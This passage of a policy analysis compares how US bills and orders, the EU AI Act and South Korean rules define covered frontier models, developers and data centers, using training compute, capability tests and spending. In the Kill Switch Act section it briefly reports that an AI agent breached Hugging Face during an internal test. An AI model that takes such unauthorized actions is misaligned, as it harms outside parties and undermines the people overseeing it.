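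How far lawmakers should lower the threshold to catch such models depends on what the law requires of covered developers. If they only have to send a form and some test results, a threshold of 10^25 may be tolerable even with hundreds of models above it. That threshold would be much harder to justify with fines of $1 million a day. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off for regulation in general, where specific rules are easier to follow and enforce but can quickly become outdated.

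Another possible fix is "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a training run by a factor for the efficiency of the methods. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Ho's range for the annual gain in efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so the factor after two years could be anywhere from 4 to 2,500. It would also differ between developers, who keep their best methods secret. A regulator could defend a count of operations in court far more easily than such an uncertain multiplier, so direct tests of a model's abilities are a more realistic supplement to the count.

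### Smaller sites and the 2025 definition

Better methods also shrink the facility needed for a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and, if methods improve threefold each year, would take only about 1,000 in 2024. A limit on a site's chips or megawatts would need to fall just as quickly to keep covering that ability.

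Section 3(m) of Biden's 2025 order differs because its standard rises as the best models improve. The site with 1,000 chips can match the best model of 2022, but the best model of 2024 is better. If every developer adopted the same improvements at once, all would benefit equally, and matching the leaders would take as much compute as before. Smaller sites get closer to the standard only when the strongest models are not the ones that used the most compute.

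By mid-2025 that had happened. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days takes 73,000 H100 equivalents, which would draw about 59 megawatts if they were as efficient as Abilene's computing equipment. Matching Grok 4's capability score with o3's methods takes no more than about 9,200 H100 equivalents and 7.5 megawatts. A site can qualify under either half of the definition, so the easier half determines how large it must be. The requirement may be somewhat higher, since Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and a site developing such a model from scratch would also have to train the teacher model.

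The word "approximately" further reduces the compute required. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's scale. If an official accepted a model 0.2 units below the leader as an approximate match, a developer with equally good methods would need e^(−0.2/0.168), or 30%, of the leader's compute. The estimates for the three Llama generations give a range of 19% to 37%. At 30%, a site with about 22,000 chips would be enough if the leader needed 73,000.

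An official could also set the margin in months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Under a four-month margin, a typical leading open-weight model would count as roughly matching the state of the art, and the sites capable of training it would qualify.

Whether Google's Papillion site qualifies could depend on whether the definition measures compute or model performance. The site fails the compute half of the definition under a nine-month limit, because it would need 548 days to match a training run on trend for December 2026. If a developer could match the resulting model's performance with an eighth of the compute, as o3 did with Grok 4, Papillion would need about 69 days and would qualify on performance. That result would depend on training methods that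 the site's owner may not know and that an official could not inspect.

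## Definitions based on a model's abilities or its developer's size

Lawmakers who distrust training compute can instead test a model's abilities or look at its developer's revenue and spending. A capability test could cover a model like o3, which matched Grok 4's score with at most an eighth of the compute. A developer's size is easier to establish because companies already record their revenue and spending, but it is only indirect evidence of what their models can do.

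### Public benchmarks and classified ones

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or in similar assessments. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks, and many scores are public, so outsiders could apply this definition too. But the memorandum didn't name any benchmarks or specify how close to the best model counted as "near". Developers can also raise scores by training on published questions, and a benchmark stops distinguishing the strongest models once they all score close to 100%.

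Whether a model met the definition had little practical effect, because the memorandum mainly called for the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A developer faced no penalty for misjudging whether its model qualified.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), replaced public benchmarks with secret ones. It gave agencies until August 1, 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the phrase could refer to setting the general threshold or to deciding whether a particular model meets it.

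Keeping tests of hacking ability secret makes sense because publishing them could help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train on them. But with the tests secret, a company cannot work out its own status. It can ask the government about a model still under development, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate".

The 2026 test is narrower than the memorandum's in one way, because it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It is broader in another, because it could cover a specialized hacking model that is not general-purpose.

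Developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. It also notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government may still be able to restrict a company that stays out of the voluntary program.

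### Models that "could be modified"

Senator Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S. 5061, would require providers to give the NSA a covered model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding, the bill covers a model, or a system combining several, if it does well, or "could be modified" to do well, on tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and periodically reassess them.

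The words "could be modified" matter because a developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, and a user with the weights might remove that training with little compute. However, with enough further training, almost any model could be modified to do almost anything. The phrase therefore needs a compute limit, just as Biden's definition of a frontier AI data center needed a time limit. The board could set one by testing only what someone could achieve with, say, 1% of the original training compute.

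Test results also depend on how many tries a model gets. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 3% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one success is 26% in ten attempts (1 − 0.97^10) and 95% in a hundred. A developer that ran ten attempts could truthfully report that the model never broke in, while the NSA could run a hundred and find the model dangerous. Better tools or more time to reason can also change the result. According to King & Spalding, the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results.

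The disagreement could be expensive, since a provider that failed to give access could be fined at least $100,000 a day. The attorney general would have to give notice and seven days to comply before enforcing the bill, which would help a company that had honestly misjudged its model. It is less clear when the fines would stop. They accrue while the model is available without guidance from the NSA's testing, so a company that handed over its model on the seventh day might still owe $2.1 million if the testing took another 21 days and the model stayed on sale.

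S. 5061 does not require a provider to fix anything or wait for approval after the NSA tests its model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would go further. Providers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, unless the government missed its own deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under that bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules for "covered foundation models". Commerce would also designate models under Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, using capability thresholds it developed after consulting companies and researchers, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Leaving the details to an agency lets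 the tests change quickly, but companies will not know which models are covered until the agency acts.

A capability test is hardest to use in a ban on development. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September to permanently prohibit "artificial superintelligence". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines it partly as systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A company would need to know whether a model would meet that description before building it, when it could not yet be tested. The definition is also vague about which people and tasks to use for the comparison.

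### Revenue and spending in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines company size with training compute. A developer must first have trained, or started to train, a model above the bill's 10^26 threshold. It then moves into a higher tier if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
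| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside organization |

Both totals include affiliates, and developers would have to recalculate them on the first day of each month. A startup that spends a steady $30 million a month on AI development reaches $1.02 billion in its 34th month, so it would have nearly three years to prepare. A startup that spends $125 million a month reaches $1 billion in eight months.

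The revenue figure is for the whole business, whereas the spending figure covers only AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A retailer with very large sales and a small AI laboratory would therefore stay out of the higher tiers. Costs with more than one purpose are harder to classify. If a company buys $2 billion of chips and uses them half the time for training and half for answering customers, it could argue that only $1 billion is "attributable" to development. The bill counts costs paid or incurred even if the company's accounts don't treat them as an immediate expense, so the company couldn't postpone its coverage by spreading the cost of the chips over several years.

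The upper tier requires ten times as much spending as the lower one but a hundred times as much revenue. A laboratory that earned $4 billion and spent $30 billion on research over three years would stay in the lower tier, although that spending is three times what the upper tier requires. A new laboratory that has spent $3 billion and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations but sells nothing would be an ordinary frontier developer, with reporting duties but no obligation to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

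The sponsors' June discussion draft would have left that laboratory out completely. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft required every frontier developer to have revenue above $50 million, whereas California and New York use revenue only to identify large developers. California sets its cutoff at $500 million in a single year and has no spending test. The FRONTIER Act's lower figure is better suited to a laboratory that raises billions from investors long before it has many customers, but a spending test alone would suit such a laboratory even better. The Act's figures come from the July bill, and Trahan's revision may change them.

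### Computing cost and sales in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Besides its $100 million test for computing costs, the bill would cover an operator offering a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast.

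The cost test would miss some of the best models. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, o3's training run of at most 6.3 × 10^25 operations would have cost no more than about $44 million. The test does use a standard cloud price, so a company that owns its chips cannot avoid it by claiming a lower training cost.

The revenue test could leave new models uncovered at first. A system released in January earned nothing the previous year, so even the largest laboratory could argue that its newest model was not covered until the following January, when a successor might already have replaced it. This argument fails if "system" means a product, such as a chatbot, and includes each new model inside it, but a regulator would want the definition to say so explicitly.

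OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response two days later. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill might not have covered it, because the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

### The case for regulating companies

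The Hugging Face breach supports an argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They proposed applying frontier AI rules to the companies that develop the most powerful models. Something like a company's spending on AI research and development would determine whether the rules applied, instead of each model's training compute. Financial regulators have long supervised banks and insurers as institutions, in addition to any rules for particular products.

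Many of the things a regulator would want to change are company-wide practices, such as how the company protects weights, who can approve a risky experiment and whether employees can report problems safely. One audit can cover those practices for every model the company has, including unreleased ones. A definition based on spending also counts experiments and other work outside final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that this work took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

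That other work may become the main concern. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. Such self-improvement could happen over many small experiments inside a laboratory, with no single model that an outsider would recognize as the dangerous one.

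According to King & Spalding, AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokerage firms. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a stricter system of federal charters like those of national banks. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". That omission matters more than the $1 billion figure, which only determines who grants a charter, because without a definition it is unclear which companies need one.

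The main objection to regulating by developer size is that a small company can develop a dangerous model. With distillation and efficient methods, a firm that has spent $200 million could publish weights that help thousands of people attack computer networks. The FRONTIER Act would not cover that firm at all if its model took less than 10^26 operations to train. Supervising the company also does little once other people have downloaded its model.

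Developers can avoid a spending threshold, too. Two laboratories without common ownership could share research while each spends just under $1 billion, and a regulator would have to prove that they were one project. A company-wide rule can also burden a well-funded laboratory's harmless side projects.

These objections are strongest against a law that uses company size alone. Developer size is a sensible trigger for rules on security, internal experiments and governance, because new abilities are most likely to appear first at the developers with the largest budgets. It is a poor trigger for rules on the misuse of a known ability, because smaller developers gain that ability within a year or two.

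### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Two newer proposals would give the government more power over frontier models than the FRONTIER Act would. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license, based on independent testers' work, before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.

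Public descriptions of both proposals focus on these powers. Hashim and colleagues compare the two but don't say how either would determine what it covers. The SAFE AI sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" without defining them and describes the legislation as built to adapt as technology changes.

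The powers a law gives regulators limit how it can define the models or developers it covers. A licensing law has to let a developer find out before release whether it needs a license, so a secret benchmark would work only if the regulator had to answer inquiries promptly. A law that requires testing before internal use needs an earlier trigger, because engineers may start using a model the day training ends. Evaluators who work inside a company need to arrive before the model is finished, which favors a definition based on planned compute or company spending.

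### Which test a company can live with

The tests differ most in what a developer can learn for itself.

| Test | Can a developer know in advance? | Who decides? | Main source of dispute | Is a new company covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum | Roughly, from public scores | Agencies using the term | Meaning of "near" | Yes, if its model scores well |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only by asking | NSA director | Classified results | Yes, if it volunteers |
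| S. 5061 | Partly, depending on what the board publishes | Board sets the tests | How testers modify and prompt the model | Yes, from its first strong model |
| FRONTIER Act tiers | Yes, from its accounts | Bill sets the amounts | Which spending counts | Higher tiers only after sales pass $50 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mostly | Bill sets the amounts | Cloud prices and what counts as one system | Not until it has large sales |

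A dispute about spending is usually easier to settle than one about a model's abilities. If a company claims it spent $950 million and the regulator finds $1.05 billion, a court can go through the invoices. If the NSA uses classified tasks to decide that a model is good at hacking, the company may not be allowed to see the evidence. That is tolerable in a voluntary program, but a law with daily fines would need some way to appeal, such as a judge or reviewer with a security clearance who could examine the tests.

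Capability tests are better at covering new and small companies. They also keep tracking the danger as training methods improve, whereas a compute threshold has to be lowered to do so. But a fixed test covers more and more models over time. A hacking ability that only one laboratory's model has today may be common in three years, and the test would then cover dozens of models that nobody would call "frontier". The NSA's director can respond by raising the capability threshold, but the older ability would be just as dangerous unless defenses had improved.

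### A data center with no model to test

A capability test cannot be applied directly to a new data center because it evaluates models, not hardware. Officials would have to predict which company would use the site, what data and methods it would have, and what the resulting model could do. Two identical buildings would be classified differently if a leading AI laboratory used one and a film studio used the other.

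Officials could instead set a threshold at the number of chips needed to train a model with the ability, but that number would soon become too small to be useful. Suppose the NSA finds in December 2026 that a model trained with 10^25 operations has a dangerous hacking ability. Training it in 100 days takes about 1,460 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization. If the compute needed for the same ability falls three- to tenfold a year, a site opening in December 2028 would need only 15 to 160 H100s. Small developers may not get the full benefit of better methods, but even if they needed several times as many chips, those would fit in an ordinary server room. A rule based on that estimate would cover a huge number of facilities, most of which would never train such a model.

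Company size also works poorly for defining a data center. The owner may be a property firm that has large revenue but spends nothing on AI development, while the tenant that trains models there may own no data center.

A law could avoid both problems by attaching duties to a site once a tenant trains or stores a covered model there. The operator would then have to protect the model's weights, whatever the size of the building, but would not have to predict anything. The evaluation agreements in Biden's lease terms worked partly this way.

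### A compute filter followed by tests

A law can use training compute first, because it is available before a model exists, and then capability tests, which are more informative once the model exists. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has this basic structure. According to Biometric Update, some of the bill's Energy Department evaluations would be classified, and they would look for dangers such as loss of control and foreign adversaries using a model as a weapon. But a model's results would not change whether the bill covered it.

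A better design would use tests to decide which models need strict regulation. Suppose Congress set the filter at 10^25 operations and required only a short notice and basic protection of the weights for models that reached it. The regulator or an approved tester would examine each model during training and again before anyone used it for real work. The developer of a model with none of the listed abilities would have no further duties unless it later made substantial changes to the model. If a model came close to a dangerous level, its developer would face audits, stricter security requirements and perhaps a delay before release. These duties would start somewhat below the dangerous level because users may later improve the model with better tools.

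This design still misses strong models below the filter, so the regulator would need the power to designate them individually. Fair notice would be less of a problem if the heavier duties began only after the developer had received a written decision and had time to comply or appeal. The regulator could base its decision on public benchmarks, incident reports or its own tests of models that anyone can download.

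Staffing is likely to be the limiting factor. If each test took 21 days and one team could examine one model at a time, 30 models a year would need two teams, and 200 would need twelve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly predicts that a proposal for mandatory assessments would have force only in proportion to the testing agency's capacity. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Lowering the threshold to catch more efficient models would weaken that argument, because many more developers would need tests.

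The same sequence could work for data centers. An operator would report a large cluster's speed when it opened, and tenants would have to tell the operator before starting a training run above the filter. The site's security duties would increase only if the model turned out to have one of the listed abilities, and they would end when the weights left the site.

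## Comparable definitions outside the United States

The European Union and South Korea also use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety work, and the EU has a legal term for a very large AI facility. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a relative definition with a fixed number, which none of the US texts does.

### A relative definition with a number attached

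The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it individually. Article 3(64) defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, uses the same wording.

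The EU definition is close to Biden's "approximately match or surpass" the state of the art, but it omits "approximately", so a literal reading would exclude a model slightly behind the leaders. It compares only capabilities, so a record-sized training run does not qualify a model by itself. The word "recorded" also suggests a comparison with known results, which would leave models that laboratories have built but kept secret out of the comparison.

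On its own, the definition would cover very few models, and the list would change whenever a better one appeared. But Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. If training compute has followed its trend, the largest runs of December 2026 use about 300 times the EU figure. The presumption therefore covers many models that are far from the most advanced, and the threshold falls further behind the leading models every year.

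The lower threshold covers some strong models that the US threshold does not, probably including OpenAI's o3, which took at most 6.3 × 10^25 operations to train.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

*Article 52*, as published online by the European Commission, requires a provider (the company that develops a model or has it developed) to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. If a developer plans a 100-day training run of 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate, the run passes the 10^25 threshold on day 20, and a deadline based only on that moment would fall on day 34. But a company that has reserved enough chips for five times the threshold already knows it will pass, so its two weeks start before training does. The FRONTIER Act is less clear about models still in training.

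The provider can send arguments against the classification with its notification, but they must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the provider must base these arguments on the model's capabilities. If the evidence is too weak, the Commission has to reject the arguments, and the model stays in the category. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

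A provider that notifies before training has no finished model to test, so it would have to rely on forecasts or on results from smaller models.

It is also unclear how a provider could rebut the presumption for an ordinary model. Take a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that performs about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023. It does not match today's most advanced models, so it does not meet the definition in Article 3(64), and its provider could argue that this rebuts the presumption. The Commission could answer that Article 52 requires proof about risks, and that falling behind the frontier is too common to count as exceptional. If the Commission took that view consistently, the fixed compute threshold would matter much more than the definition based on the most advanced models.

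### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific advisory panel. The criteria, which the Act lists in an annex, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

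This power lets the Commission cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose estimated training compute is well under the threshold. But the Commission has to notice each model and justify a separate decision for it, which would be slow if there were dozens of such models.

Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after at least six months if it has detailed new reasons. The article has no equivalent procedure for a provider that failed to rebut the 10^25 presumption. The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of all models in the category is published, while protecting trade secrets.

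### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the obligations took effect. The guidelines add a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. According to the Commission's summary, a model above this threshold is general-purpose if it can also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have basic documentation and copyright obligations. Providers of models in the systemic-risk category must also assess and reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, including loss of control over the model.

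The output condition excludes some large but narrow models, such as one that only predicts the weather, but it can still cover narrow models that generate speech or images.

In an annex on estimating training compute, the European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based approach and an architecture-based one, which correspond to the two methods described at the start. Near a threshold, the choice of inputs can determine whether the estimate exceeds it. The twelve-day training stage in *Thomson* is above the lower EU threshold at a utilization of 85% or 40%, but at 20%, the bottom of the normal range, it would come to 5.9 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold.

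Recital 111 counts the computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The 0.8 × 10^25 operations used to generate attempts in the earlier reinforcement-learning example would therefore almost certainly count. The FRONTIER Act leaves open whether such operations count.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data does little to address distillation. When DeepSeek-R1 generates 4 billion tokens for a student model, it performs about 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or 3 × 10^20 operations. Adding these to the student's own training compute in the earlier example raises the total only from 7.7 × 10^20 to about 1.1 × 10^21. The guidelines address part of this problem at the lower level, where, as Technology's Legal Edge describes them, a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose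 model remains general-purpose if the larger model met the test.

### When changing a model creates new duties

The Commission also has a numerical guide for companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company becomes a provider if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is an indication of such a change.

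If the company cannot know or estimate the original total, it uses a fallback limit instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this limit as a third of the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and a third of the 10^25 threshold for those with systemic risk. A company that crosses the systemic-risk limit has to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

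This rule resolves most of the questions the FRONTIER Act raises about startups. The firm that uses 10^21 operations to adapt a model trained with 5 × 10^26 to legal work is far below either limit. The startup that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 is below the limit if the original total is known, because a third of that total is 3 × 10^25. But if the laboratory has kept the total secret and the startup cannot estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification makes the startup a provider.

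One-third is also a very high threshold for the largest models. A company could add 1.5 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 without reaching it, although that addition alone exceeds the usual US threshold. Reinforcement learning has improved models greatly with far smaller shares of their total compute. The Commission was right to treat the one-third figure as indicative, because it works well for exempting small firms but is poor at identifying important changes.

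### Changing the EU number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without new legislation. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block such an act. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

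It had not changed the number by July 27, 2026. The consolidated text of that date still gives 10^25 and includes the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that delayed other parts of the Act.

Like the FRONTIER Act's instruction, this one gives reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Article 51 mentions better algorithms as a reason to amend the threshold, which would justify lowering it, but keeping up with the state of the art would require raising it. When the EU AI Act entered into force, the largest released model with an Epoch AI estimate had used 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. Restoring that ratio today would require a threshold of about 6 × 10^26.

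The European Commission says in a set of questions and answers that the purpose of updating the compute threshold is to keep singling out the most advanced models. This suggests an increase, but the Commission also mentions introducing additional thresholds. It could use a second, higher threshold for duties aimed at new abilities and keep 10^25 floating-point operations for duties aimed at known ones.

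### The AI gigafactory

The EU's nearest equivalent to a frontier AI data center is an "AI gigafactory". *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* added this term in January 2026 to the law governing the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The EU definition, like Biden's, contains no number.

| Element | AI gigafactory | Frontier AI data center (revoked) |
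|---|---|---|
| What is "state of the art" | The facility | The model to be matched |
| Required ability | Everything from development to "large-scale inference" | Development only |
| Models concerned | "Very large AI models and applications" | A model that roughly matches or beats the best |
| Basis of comparison | None stated | Performance or computing resources |
| Time limit | None | "Reasonable" |
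| Services | Secure cloud access and specialized support | None |
| Energy and water | Sustainable supply is part of the definition | Clean power was a lease term |
| Several locations | Allowed, within one country or across several | "Fixed location" |

The difference in the first row matters most. A data center with the newest chips, but too few of them to train a leading model, might satisfy the EU definition because it is still a state-of-the-art facility, yet fail Biden's. A laboratory's private training cluster could satisfy Biden's definition by producing the best model in the world, yet fail the EU's, which requires a computing service with access for users.

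In December 2025, the European Parliament voted for a definition that described a facility with over 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to its *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The Council left this number out. In the preamble to its text, it instead predicts that the next frontier models will need at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful "AI factories", the EU's existing AI supercomputing centers.

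EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) turned that prediction into a condition for qualifying. The requirement is relative to Europe's own machines, so it stays the same even if American companies build sites ten times as large.

EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a non-binding presentation given before the call opened, also gives bidders minimum sizes in H100 equivalents. A medium-sized gigafactory would start with at least 25,000 and grow to at least 75,000, and a large one would start with at least 40,000 and grow to at least 100,000. Agence Europe reports that the published call has the same minimums for large sites. The biggest AI factory has about 25,000 advanced chips, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025),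 so a medium-sized gigafactory that met the minimums would start at about that size and grow to about three times it.

Converting chips to H100 equivalents makes bids comparable, but it also changes the test, because the Council's preamble refers to the number of processors. If the conversion were based on 8-bit speed, about 30,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems would count as 75,000 H100s, though 30,000 is only slightly more processors than the largest AI factory already has.

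### How a gigafactory compares with the frontier

Even at full size, the minimum gigafactory would be small by current US standards. The larger kind, with 100,000 H100 equivalents, would be about as fast as Colossus 1 was in January 2025. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, it could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 73 days. A training run of the size the trend projects for December 2026 would take 439 days.

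The sites will also open much later. EuroHPC JU expects to select them in early 2027 and have them running within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year from 10^27 operations in April 2026, it would reach about 5.6 × 10^28 by October 2028. Within the 8.6-month economic limit, 100,000 H100 equivalents could supply 3% of that. Winning bids may be larger, since the scoring rewards additional chips, but a site near the minimum would almost certainly fail the compute half of Biden's definition. It could pass the performance half only with unusually efficient methods. The Council's estimate of what frontier models would require therefore looks far too low.

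Some gigafactories might not meet Trump's 100-megawatt threshold. With hardware as efficient as Abilene's, computing equipment equivalent to 75,000 H100s would draw about 61 megawatts, and the whole site would draw 73 to 91 megawatts.

The EU rules handle multi-site projects better than Biden's order did. A November 2025 draft of the regulation required the sites of one gigafactory to have very fast links and work as a single technical unit. According to EuroHPC JU's presentation, at least one site must also reach full size by itself. The three linked campuses in the earlier example, with 50,000 H100s each, would fail despite having 150,000 in total. If one campus had 75,000, the project could qualify, and the other two could be any size. This requirement prevents a consortium from combining many small sites into a gigafactory, but it also excludes some networks that could train a larger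 model than a qualifying site.

### What a gigafactory receives

The label brings public funding. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, directly or by buying computing time in advance, and the host country has to match it. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, the national share is also capped at 17%, so private investors cover about two-thirds of the cost.

According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), a medium-sized project can receive up to €500 million from the EU over both phases, and a large one up to €1 billion. Four medium-sized projects and three large ones would cost the EU €5 billion, or €10 billion with national matching. In return, public authorities get computing time. EuroHPC JU has since moved the deadlines, so bids for large projects closed on December 3, 2026, and bids for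 medium-sized ones are due on February 4, 2027.

As with Biden's leases, the vague definition does little harm when applicants are competing for a benefit. But the EU arrangement is more practical, because the regulation can keep its general wording for years while officials set new minimums in each call.

### South Korea's high-performance AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Enforcement Decree that supplies many of its details took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. Companies whose systems exceed it may have to prepare a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life.

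The threshold may not be sufficient by itself. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combined it with risk-based criteria. Companies would also have to submit the results of their safety measures. The rules can apply to foreign developers, including US laboratories, whose conduct affects the Korean market.

The number comes from US Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, although Asia Business Daily attributed it that September to a US national security memorandum. The newspaper also reported that no model yet met the standard, but Epoch AI's estimates indicate that Grok-3 and Grok 4 met the compute threshold. The standard's additional criteria might explain the difference, or officials may not have accepted outside estimates of figures that developers keep private.

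The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. The threshold is a total number of operations, and a computer that performed that many every second would need about 50 billion H100s.

South Korea may be the first single country with safety obligations for frontier AI, but the EU's duties for systemic-risk models took effect earlier, in August 2025. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called their obligations a world first. The EU also covers more models. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold it in both markets would have to notify the European Commission but would fall below the Korean threshold. The Korean government can change its threshold without a new vote in the legislature because it is set in regulations under the Act.

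### The definitions side by side

The table separates the EU's relative definition of high-impact capabilities from its compute presumption, because they move differently. It includes Biden's definition for comparison.

| What is defined | Test | Does it move? | Who updates it? | Duty or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-impact capabilities | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes, as models improve | Commission can add benchmarks | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
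| EU: presumption of those capabilities | Over 10^25 operations | No | Commission, up or down | Notify within two weeks; same risk duties unless rebutted |
| EU: general-purpose model | Over 10^23 operations, plus certain outputs | No | Commission, in its guidelines | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU: AI gigafactory | Large facility for the full life of very large models; three to four times Europe's best AI factory to qualify | Only with Europe's own sites | Council for the definition, EuroHPC JU for the minimums | Public funding in return for computing time |
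| South Korea: high-performance AI | At least 10^26 operations, with further risk criteria in the draft notice | No | Government, by regulation | Risk management and user protection |
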